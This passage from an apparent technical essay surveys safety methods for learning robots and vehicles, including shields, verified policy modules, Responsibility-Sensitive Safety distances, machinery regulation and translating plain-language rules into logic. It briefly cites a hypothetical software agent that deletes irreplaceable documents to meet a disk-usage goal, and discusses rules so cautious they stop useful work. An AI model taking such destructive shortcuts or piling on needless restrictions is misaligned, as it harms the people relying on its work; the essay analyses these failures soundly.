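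The model must include every transition that exists in reality, and this requirement is easy to reverse by mistake. One sentence in the paper by Carr and colleagues instead requires every transition in the model to exist in reality, which contradicts their own definition and would let an engineer leave the wet floor out of the model.

To make the cart's model conform, the engineer can include every strength of braking that might occur. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the resulting rule for a vehicle whose brakes slow it by *B*, where a disturbance can take away up to *D* of that. The distance to the obstacle must exceed

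v² / (2(B − D))

With *B* = 2 and *D* = 1, this is the wet-floor rule. The next table shows how the rule gets stricter as the engineer allows for larger disturbances. The last column compares the fastest docking under each rule with the ideal approach on a dry floor, ignoring the length of the time steps.

| Largest loss of braking (m/s²) | Distance required at top speed (m) | Delay on a dry floor (s) |
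|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 20.00 | 6.7 |

Allowing for the wet floor therefore adds almost nothing to the distance the cart needs to stop. The extra distance rises steeply only as *D* approaches *B*, and if the brakes might fail completely, no distance is enough. Fulton and Platzer reject leaving out unlikely disturbances, because one with a 5% chance may still occur during a long drive.

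Certificates based on sampled runs instead of a model depend on a similar condition. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) assumes that training runs are representative of runs in operation. If all 299 test dockings took place in dry weather, they support a claim of less than 1% risk only for dry weather.

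### Checking the model during the run

The robot can also compare its observations with the model as it goes. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built a method on this called justified speculative control. Before training, the engineer uses a theorem prover to show that a controller keeps the rule whichever of several permitted actions it picks, provided that the robot moves according to given equations. A program then derives two tests from the proof. The controller test determines whether the proof covers an action in the present state, and the model test determines whether the last observed step fits the equations. At each step:

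1. The program applies the model test to the last step.
2. If that step fits, the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller test.
3. If it does not fit, the learner may choose any action.
4. The robot carries out the action, and the learner updates its policy.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the robot stays safe both during learning and under the final policy, as long as every step fits the model. They also assume that the learner observes the complete state.

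On the wet floor, the cart passes the model test while it coasts, because the water affects only its braking. The first mismatch appears after it starts braking 0.38 m from the edge, when the sensor measures 1.1 m/s instead of 1.0. By then the cart is less than 0.27 m from the edge and needs about 0.6 m to stop. The test can detect a departure from the model only after it has happened, so it helps only if the robot can still recover. Testing the brakes in the middle of the floor would give an earlier warning, unless only the last few metres are wet.

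The obvious objection to step 3 is that it lifts all restrictions when the surroundings have just behaved unexpectedly, which is when caution matters most. Fulton and Platzer reply that the controller test is no longer justified then, because an action that is safe under the model's equations may be dangerous in reality. For example, full braking that is safe on a dry road can make a car skid on ice. While the model test fails, they also give the learner a different reward, which increases as the observed motion gets closer to the model's prediction. This should lead the learner back to states that the model describes. In a simulated cruise control, the approach reduced the number of unsafe states, though they call the experiments preliminary. In *Safe AI for CPS* they describe it as a best effort and acknowledge that the guarantees are lost unless the departures from the model are bounded.

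The first argument shows that the old restrictions may be useless, but not that a free choice is better. On the wet floor, braking is still the cart's best action, and a learner allowed to choose freely might accelerate instead. The new reward for agreement with the model could make matters worse. Coasting on the wet floor matches the model perfectly and braking does not, so the reward favours coasting toward the edge. If the engineer knows a fallback that is reasonable under most conditions, such as braking, the cart should use it whenever the model test fails. Free exploration makes more sense in a simulator, or for a robot without such a fallback.

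Fulton and Platzer's later method, model update learning, is more cautious. The engineer supplies several models, and the robot has to pass the controller tests of every model that the data have not yet ruled out. If the cart started with a dry-floor and a wet-floor model, it would at first have to obey *d* ≥ *v*²/2. One braking step that takes 0.2 m/s off its speed would rule out the wet floor and relax the rule to *d* ≥ *v*²/4. This works if one of the models is right. If every model assumes the same grip everywhere, the relaxed rule can still leave the cart too little room to stop when there is a puddle at the edge.

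### Sensors that leave the state uncertain

Suppose the floor is dry, but the cart's distance sensor reads 0.50 m when the true distance is 0.40 m. The cart is moving at 1.2 m/s, and the shield allows coasting because it calculates that the cart will be at 0.38 m afterwards. The cart ends up at 0.28 m instead and goes over the edge at nearly 0.6 m/s, even though the model of the brakes is exact. A 10 cm margin on every reading, like the 5 cm margin for the distance to people, would have blocked this step.

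Carr and colleagues deal with the general case, in which the readings leave several states possible. Their program keeps a list of all states that fit the history. After each action, it works out which states could follow according to the model and deletes those that don't fit the new reading. The list doesn't need probabilities. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the next reading is, the robot can still follow the rule from every state on the new list without knowing which one it is in.

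In the coarse version of the cart, suppose the speed is 3 and the sensor can't distinguish five free cells from six. Keeping this speed would leave two or three free cells. The cart can stop with three but not with two, so the shield makes it slow down even if six cells were actually free. A more precise sensor would let the cart keep its speed in that case.

Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six simulated grid environments. In one, the learner must escape a maze of hidden traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. In another, it must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The table shows violations by REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the environments. An episode can have at most one violation.

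| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also helped with learning, because the rewards were rare and the learner had to survive long enough to find them. In the maze, random actions led to a crash after about 12 steps on average, but with the shield they led to the exit after about 47. In an environment with patrolling robots, the unshielded learner learned to stay in a safe corner, which gave it a reward of −100 when the best possible was 991. But the shield did little in the environment with the faster robot, where it seldom blocked anything and random actions reached the door only 8% of the time. Giving the learner the list of possible states without the shield made learning faster but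 did not prevent violations.

In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. When Carr and colleagues then switched it off suddenly, the learner depended on it too much, like the snake that won fewer games without the shield it had trained with. In the gradual version, they applied the shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the learner began to receive penalties for dangerous actions while the shield still blocked most of them. This came close to the result with a permanent shield, but it still had 27 violations, each of which would mean a wrecked cart.

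The theorem predicts the zeros in the second row when the model conforms. They don't show what happens when a sensor fails in a way the model excludes. If a reading is impossible for every state on the list, the list becomes empty and the program can raise an alarm. A plausible false reading is more dangerous. If the model assumes an exact sensor, a reading of 0.50 m instead of 0.40 m deletes the true state and keeps the false one, so the list isn't empty and the program raises no alarm.

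### Proofs about a learned policy

A shield works with any policy, but it needs computing time at every step, and the action it substitutes may not suit the task. Some researchers therefore try to prove safety properties of the network itself. This is difficult because existing verification tools can handle only networks far smaller than the models that interpret images and language for modern robots.

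Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid the problem by splitting the policy in two. In their system, FEARL, a large controller converts camera images and written instructions into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors and picks the action. A verification program looks for sensor readings at which the module satisfies the safety rules whatever numbers the controller sends. At these certified readings, the controller can misinterpret an image or an instruction without causing a violation. At all other readings, a shield checks each action during operation and replaces it if necessary.

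The results in simulation were:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Steps changed by the shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

No episodes contained a violation with the shield, compared with up to 2.7% without it. Of the two indoor versions, the one with the off-the-shelf controller had the larger certified share, but its success rate fell by 12 percentage points with the shield, compared with two for the other version. Corsi and colleagues point out that how often the shield intervenes also depends on how often the robot visits the uncertified part, so the certified share alone is a poor guide to how much shielding will reduce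 performance.

The certificate is statistical. With 99.99% confidence, the module breaks the rules in at most 0.5% of the certified volume. But a robot doesn't spread its time evenly over all possible inputs, so Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of violations by multiplying the 0.5% by a factor for how strongly the robot's time is concentrated. In the indoor task with the custom controller, a factor of 250 would raise the bound to nearly 100%, making it useless as a guarantee. A factor that large is plausible because the inputs are 11 laser distances and 12 numbers from the controller, and most combinations of these never occur in practice.

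The certificate also covers only the choice of the next action. One indoor rule forbids driving forward or turning left when the three leftmost laser distances are all below 0.2 m. The robot advances about 6 cm per step, so 0.2 m leaves it roughly three steps. The cart needs a metre to stop from top speed, so a module could obey a 0.2 m rule perfectly and still drive it over the edge.

Corsi and colleagues then tried a version of the system on a wheeled robot in a small room. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, and collided in 27.8% of episodes without it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. Eighteen episodes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. The way the system handled missing data is a bigger concern. When a laser beam returned no valid reading, the program entered the maximum distance of 3 m,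 so an object that doesn't reflect the beam looks like free space. The certificate is still correct for the numbers the module receives. Entering zero instead would be safer, but the robot would treat every missing reading as an obstacle and might hardly move.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the whole policy small enough to verify. They train it to limit the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes, then analyse it. For an observation with an error of up to 0.01 in each input, a program calculates guaranteed bounds on the policy's two outputs, forward speed and turning speed. The program then takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each output, simulates all nine combinations for one control step and checks for collisions. He and colleagues prove only the bounds,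 and state that the collision check is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety".

They report the share of visited states that pass, which they call the safety rate. It says surprisingly little about collisions:

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety constraint | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| RCPO, limit on average cost | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| He and colleagues' method, simulation | 1.7% | 99.1% |
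| The same method, real robot | 8.0% | 99.2% |

The collision rates vary widely between random seeds, so the ranking of the simulated policies is uncertain. The last two rows are more informative. Over 500 trials on the real robot, the collision rate was almost five times as high as in simulation, while the safety rate stayed the same. He and colleagues interpret the stable safety rate as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins despite sensor noise and motor delays. But the test does not account for motor delays, so it could miss collisions that they cause. The safety rate is also an average, which hides rare failures. A 300-step run with one fatal step still has a safety rate of 99.7%, and in the simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states had passed the test.

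Their result does support the more modest claim that average cost is not enough to judge a policy. RCPO had the lowest average cost of all the constrained methods, but it collided more often in simulation than the policy of He and colleagues and had a lower safety rate.

### Running without the filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train humanoid robots with a safety filter, then remove the filter after training. These robots have little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. In the simulator, a barrier function limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle to *αh*, where *h* is the distance to the obstacle and *α* is a constant. With *α* = 2 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy proposes a higher speed, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the limit, and the policy loses reward for needing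 it.

The proof concerns a much simpler object, a point that can change its velocity instantly. With the filter on and time steps of length Δt, its margin after *k* steps satisfies

hₖ ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ(Δt)/(αΔt)

where *μ*(Δt) is the largest error that comes from dividing continuous motion into steps. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter, but for any fixed length it may allow the point slightly past the boundary. The bound also assumes that the point stays within a bounded region. It doesn't apply to the policy without the filter, or to a body with momentum, such as the cart.

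Whether the policy is safe without the filter is therefore a question for experiments. Yang and colleagues tested each version of a simple 2D navigation task in 1,000 random environments:

| Safety measures in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

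A policy trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than a policy trained with no safety measures. Most of the success without the filter came from the reward. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than a percentage point, which could be chance, although the gap grew to about four points when random disturbances affected the motion. The filter's clearer benefits were fewer violations and faster learning during training. The best policy still failed more often without the filter, in 73 of 1,000 environments compared with 10 with it.

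A Unitree G1 humanoid then ran policies trained this way, with no filter during operation. It steered around obstacles when the operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high, where a policy without the safety training stumbled. These demonstrations show that the method can work on a complex machine. Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

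For the cart, a small verified module would be the better choice, provided that its rule takes speed into account. The engineer could verify that the module never coasts or accelerates if the next state would violate *d* ≥ *v*²/2. This rule also concerns only the next action, but braking always keeps the cart inside the set of states that satisfy it, whether the floor is wet or dry. If the verification covers every input and the cart starts inside the set, the cart never crosses the edge. The braking deceleration of 1 m/s² is still the engineer's assumption, and an oil spill would be enough to make it wrong.

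## Rules that begin as law, standards or ordinary language

Most safety rules reach the engineer in words rather than formulas. A manager says "don't hurt anyone", a traffic law requires a safe distance, or a standard lists a hazard. Someone then has to decide what the robot should measure, and this decision determines which dangers the rule misses and how many harmless actions it forbids.

### "Do no harm"

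Isaac Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 story, forbids robots to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a planning program could obey it. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

They did not try to define harm. Instead, the user lists facts that the agent must leave as they are, using two kinds of constraint. Let *W*₀ be the situation at the start, *Wⱼ* the situation after the *j*-th action and *Wₙ* the situation at the end. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if

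C holds in W₀ ⇒ C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n

It satisfies restore(*C*), given a goal *G*, if

C holds in W₀ ⇒ C holds in Wₙ, or G requires C to be false

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, while the order overrides a restore constraint. Suppose a closed gate is on the cart's route. Under dont-disturb(gate closed), the cart can never pass. Under restore(gate closed), the cart may open the gate, drive through and close it again, but it leaves the gate open if the manager orders it to.

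Both constraints refer to the starting situation, so the robot does not have to repair what was already wrong. If somebody left the gate open overnight, the temporal-logic rule "always, the gate is closed" is broken before the cart moves, but the dont-disturb constraint is not. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is also consistent, because a robot that does nothing satisfies all of them.

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

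1. Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
2. Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner prevents the condition. If hard braking topples only loose boxes, the cart has the load strapped down first.
3. Evade: the constraint offers an alternative. If every file must either exist or be on a backup tape, the agent copies the file to tape and then deletes it.
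4. Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The comparison itself is fast. Refusing actions can shorten the planner's search because fewer plans remain, but it can also make the planner search much longer for a safe plan, or search forever.

The constraints protect only the facts that someone listed. They also leave out the second half of Asimov's law, which covers harm through inaction, because a robot that watches a shelf fall on somebody has not disturbed anything. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to harm that other people cause, but they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its work. The constraints don't handle things that a task legitimately uses up, such as the eggs in an omelette. A rule to use as few as possible could require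 the planner to examine every plan.

For a learning robot, the bigger problem is the assumption that the planner knows the full effect of every action and that nothing else changes the world. A cart that has never braked with boxes on board can't predict whether they will topple. If the planner assumes the worst about every unknown effect, dont-disturb forbids every untried action that might topple them. A restore constraint leaves more room to experiment, but it protects only things the robot can put back.

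Choosing what to measure is just as hard for a robot in the physical world. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided heat sources. Such a robot would also avoid a radiator, and it could miss a person behind cold glass.

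### "Keep a safe distance"

Drivers also have a legal duty to take reasonable care, which no sensor can measure. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a mathematical version of this duty for automated vehicles, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a rule they could prove safe because test driving can't supply the evidence. To support a claim of one fatality per billion hours, a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat those miles after any change to its planning software.

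"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets three requirements for a driving rule. The rule must be sound, which here means that it agrees with how people understand the law. It must be useful, so that the car does not block traffic. And it must be efficiently verifiable, so that someone can prove that the car obeys it. The paper's example of a rule that isn't useful is never to change lanes unless every other driver can carry on undisturbed. This is a possible reading of "be careful", but in most societies it would be too cautious.

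RSS starts from five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". For a car following another in the same lane, it turns the first of these into a minimum distance:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rear car responds after *ρ* seconds, during which it may accelerate by up to *a*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. With both cars at 20 m/s, *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car needs 43.2 m. The distance has three parts:

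| What the distance allows for | Metres |
|---|---|
| Driving at 20 m/s during the response time | 10.0 |
| Accelerating during that time instead of holding the speed | 8.2 |
| Braking at 4 m/s² behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s² | 25.0 |

If the rear car holds its speed and can brake as hard as the front car, 10 m is enough.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each such rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The condition covers present positions and speeds, and a program can check it instantly. The response, in this case braking, keeps the car safe when started from any state where the condition holds. This is the same structure as the cart's braking-based safe sets, except that here the obstacle moves.

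The proof relies on the front car braking harder than the rear car. If the two cars ever have equal speeds, the rear car is faster from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both times. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car responds within *ρ* seconds and brakes until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The cars cannot collide during that interval, and the same argument applies to the next one. A car with ten others around it can repeat the calculation for each and obey the strictest result.

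### What the formula leaves to its numbers

The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, so it has to assume a value. The next table changes only that value and keeps the others as before. The last column gives how many cars could pass in an hour if each were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking (m/s²) | Distance (m) | Cars per hour in one lane |
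|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34.8 | 1,810 |
| 8 | 43.2 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 1,350 |
| None | 68.2 | 980 |

Lowering the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead from 8 to 6 m/s² raises lane capacity by about a fifth. But if a car follows at 34.8 m and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case that the other assumptions allow, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s.

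Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and want regulators to set the numbers, with different values for wet or icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a defence of RSS, adds that a car that assumed everyone could brake like a race car would always keep extremely long distances. The objection that the formula contains a social judgement is therefore correct, and the formula's defenders agree, but the judgement consists of a few numbers that the public can inspect and dispute.

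*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined what happens on real roads and found that the formula can miss a collision during braking if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well before the front car's stopping point. But while the rear car responds and then slows to the front car's speed, it gains 2.4 m on it, so at any smaller distance the cars collide. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder, so an engineer who enters better rear brakes into the formula without reading the proof gets a wrong answer. The paper adds a term that corrects the error. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast.

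They also found that, with both cars at 25 m/s, the required distance ranges from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. A single rule for all conditions would have to require 727 m, and buyers would reject a car that left that gap on a dry summer day.

They propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "icy hill", and proving a distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. To choose, it can use weather reports, maps and occasional tests of its brakes, and it can switch to the ice region before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Engineers could start with cautious regions, such as those limited to speeds below 20 km/h, and add more permissive ones as they validate them.

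Other critics doubt that RSS has formalised the duty of care. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that its rules have equations but no logical form, so nobody can derive what follows from them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses part of this problem with a formal proof, in a theorem prover, that the model is safe and optimal in the direction of travel. The other four common-sense rules are harder. Hasuo notes that engineers have to formulate and prove RSS rules separately for each of a huge number of driving scenarios. Until the rules cover all of these, he suggests using the existing ones as a shield around a more capable controller, although this protects the car only in the scenarios already covered.

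The rules also assign blame, and that can go wrong too. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a vehicle may help somebody by departing from the proper response. For instance, a driver might speed up to make room for a truck approaching too fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left out a duty to help in this way, to keep the rule easy to check. If cars had to speed up for traffic behind them and brake for traffic ahead, the two duties could conflict, and a program could no longer treat each pair of cars separately.

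### How a safe distance affects a learning car

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) builds a safe-distance rule into training. A program uses relative distance and speed to calculate whether the car keeps the rule, and includes the result in the description of the traffic situation that it evaluates at every step.

How much the rule restricts learning depends on the traffic. Suppose a learning car may merge only if it leaves 43.2 m both in front and behind. The car is 5 m long, so it needs a gap of about 91 m. If the gaps on a busy road are 60 m long, it never merges and collects no data on how other drivers make room. Under the 6 m/s² assumption it would need 75 m, which is still more than the road offers.

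Human drivers are often less strict. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed about 14 million data points from Waymo's recordings of traffic. Just over half of the drivers kept a safety-distance rule strictly, and the others bent it, mostly by a little. Other drivers will probably cut in front of a car that always leaves a longer gap than they do.

A conservative distance is also a poor guide for choosing test cases. To test automated vehicles, *ScenePilot* (2026) generates traffic situations that are dangerous but still solvable. It calls the conservatism of RSS desirable for guarantees in operation but counterproductive for finding such situations, and replaces the RSS distances with ones based on physical limits. An engineer could likewise train a learning car at the physical limit in a simulator and keep the longer RSS distance on the road.

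Hasuo wants RSS rules to become more permissive. If the proper response may include swerving as well as braking, the car can safely follow at a shorter distance. As with the cart, a better backup plan allows more actions under an unchanged rule.

### Machines near people

The rule "stay 0.5 m from people" was unenforceable because a person can walk up to a stationary robot. The ISO standards for industrial robots include a method called speed and separation monitoring, which avoids this difficulty. It requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it, so the distance has to cover the person's movement as well as the robot's:

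distance = w(ρ + t) + vρ + s + margins

Here *w* is the person's walking speed, *v* the robot's speed and *ρ* its response time. The robot then takes *t* seconds and *s* metres to stop. The margins cover sensor error and the reach of an arm. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a response time of 0.1 s, the cart needs these distances before margins:

| Cart's speed (m/s) | Person's movement (m) | Cart's movement (m) | Total (m) |
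|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.76 | 1.20 | 2.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The rule is checkable, and it lets the cart work close to people as long as it drives slowly. But a person can still run into the cart, or trip over it once it has stopped. The rule is also stricter than necessary for anyone who isn't walking straight toward the cart. At top speed, the cart has to brake for a person 2.5 m away even if that person is walking away. A sensor that reliably measures the person's direction would justify a shorter distance, though people can turn around.

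The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery requires an independent body to assess whether products in six categories conform, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, the duty also extends to embedded systems of this kind. The listing determines who must check the machine, but it sets no distance or speed.

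Going by the summary's wording, a fixed shield that enforces *d* ≥ *v*²/4 while the cart's driving policy learns seems to fall outside this category, because the safety function itself doesn't evolve. A shield that relaxes its limits as data come in seems to fall inside it. If that reading is right, manufacturers have a reason to keep the shield fixed, even where an adaptive one would let the robot learn more. An assessor who approves an adaptive shield also has to judge the procedure that changes it, because the limits may change after the test.

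Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230*. Some older guides give 14 January, the date in the first printed version. CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, explains that an official correction later changed that date.

The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO, a European transport partnership, reports. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. They are to return through the Machinery Regulation, in a supplementary act due by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer should therefore need only one conformity assessment, but doesn't yet know all of the AI requirements it will cover.

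### Robots that cannot simply stop

Many safety rules end with an instruction to stop when in doubt. This works almost everywhere for the cart, because a stationary cart with its brakes on is in a recoverable state. But a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if a safety switch cuts the power.

The fall can cause the injury that the switch was meant to prevent. Take a robot 1.5 m tall that topples like a rigid rod. It can hit anyone within 1.5 m, and its top reaches the floor at

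√(3 × 9.81 × 1.5) ≈ 6.6 m/s

A rule that cuts the robot's power whenever someone comes within 1 m would make it fall while that person is close enough to be hit.

The robot needs another safe final state, such as kneeling, and a tested way to get there. Kneeling takes time and requires working motors, sensors and software. If it takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in the meantime, so the robot has to begin much earlier than the cart. The suspected fault may also be in a part the robot needs for kneeling. A cart can brake without its distance sensor, but the robot may be unable to kneel if its balance sensor has failed.

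The rule also affects learning, because a program early in training is uncertain most of the time, and a robot that kneels whenever it is uncertain mainly collects data about kneeling. If the engineer hangs the robot from an overhead line during training, cutting the power becomes safe again and the robot can practise walking. Like the padded barrier at the loading edge, the line has to stay in place until the engineer has tested the final policy.

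ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, meaning those that can fall when they lose power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, described the project in a talk that ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. The committee defined the standard's scope by this property because the industry can't agree on what counts as a humanoid. ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have no finished ISO standard specific to this hazard. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and likewise found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the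 technology is developing.

### Instructions in plain language

A warehouse manager usually states a rule in an ordinary sentence. A language model can translate the sentence into temporal logic, and a program can then check the formula. If the robot later does something the manager didn't want, either the translation was wrong or the sentence was too vague, and these faults need different remedies.

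Take the instruction "Do not enter the walkway until your light is green". It has at least three plausible translations:

- A: (not on walkway) U green. The cart stays off the walkway until the first green light.
- B: G (on walkway → green). The cart is on the walkway only while the light is green.
- C: G (entering walkway → green). The cart enters only on green, but may finish crossing after the light changes.

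They give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light never turns green and the cart waits forever | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| The light turns green, then red, and the cart enters on red | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| The cart enters on green and is still crossing when the light turns red | Kept | Broken | Kept |

Formula A resembles the English sentence most closely, but it has two errors. "Until" in temporal logic requires the green light to come eventually, so a cart that waits at a broken light violates the rule. The formula also allows the cart to enter on any red light after the first green. The manager can notice these errors without reading logic if she is shown the three cases and asked which are acceptable.

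Experts make such mistakes too. Weld and Etzioni offer dont-disturb(*P* and not *P*) as a way to forbid the agent from changing whether *P* is true. But their definition of dont-disturb protects only what is true at the start. "*P* and not *P*" is never true, so the constraint forbids nothing. The agent needs two constraints, one on *P* and one on "not *P*".

A model needs high accuracy on individual rules to translate a whole set correctly. If it translates 95% of rules correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all of a set of 20 right only about 36% of the time. When scoring translations, it is better to compare which runs the formulas accept than to compare the formulas symbol by symbol, because a symbol-by-symbol test marks a correct answer as wrong if it is written in a different but equivalent form.

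Vagueness is a different fault. "Drive slowly near people" translates easily into G (near → slow), and no translator could do better without more information, but someone still has to define "near" and "slow". One engineer might choose 1 m/s within 1 m of a person, and another 0.3 m/s within 5 m. If the cart passes someone standing in an aisle, the first version adds one second compared with driving at 2 m/s throughout, and the second adds 28 seconds, ignoring the time to change speed. Both versions are faithful to the sentence, but under the second the cart might hardly ever practise driving at normal speed in a busy warehouse.

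*Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the same problem with a robot that has to wash a cup. The robot can complete every washing movement without showing that the cup is clean, because "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion".

To find out which fault it is, the engineer can show the same recorded run to several people who understand the instruction. If they agree with each other but not with the formula, the translation is wrong, and a better translator can help. If they disagree with each other, the instruction is vague, and someone with the authority to set the numbers has to choose them.

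Developers can also skip the translation and give written rules directly to a language model that plans the robot's actions. The model then checks whether a plan complies. This can catch dangers that nobody has turned into a measurement, such as a loose stack of boxes above a person's head. But it leaves no formula for a second program to check, and the model's answer for the same situation may change with the wording. Conflicts between the rules need an explicit ranking, like the one that places dont-disturb constraints above the user's order and restore constraints below it.

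It is safer to let the language model reject plans but not approve anything that a measured rule forbids. Its mistakes can then make the robot too cautious without letting it cross the edge. However, the model must never be able to reject the shield's backup action. If it applied a written rule such as "avoid sudden movements near people" to emergency braking, the cart would keep rolling toward the edge.
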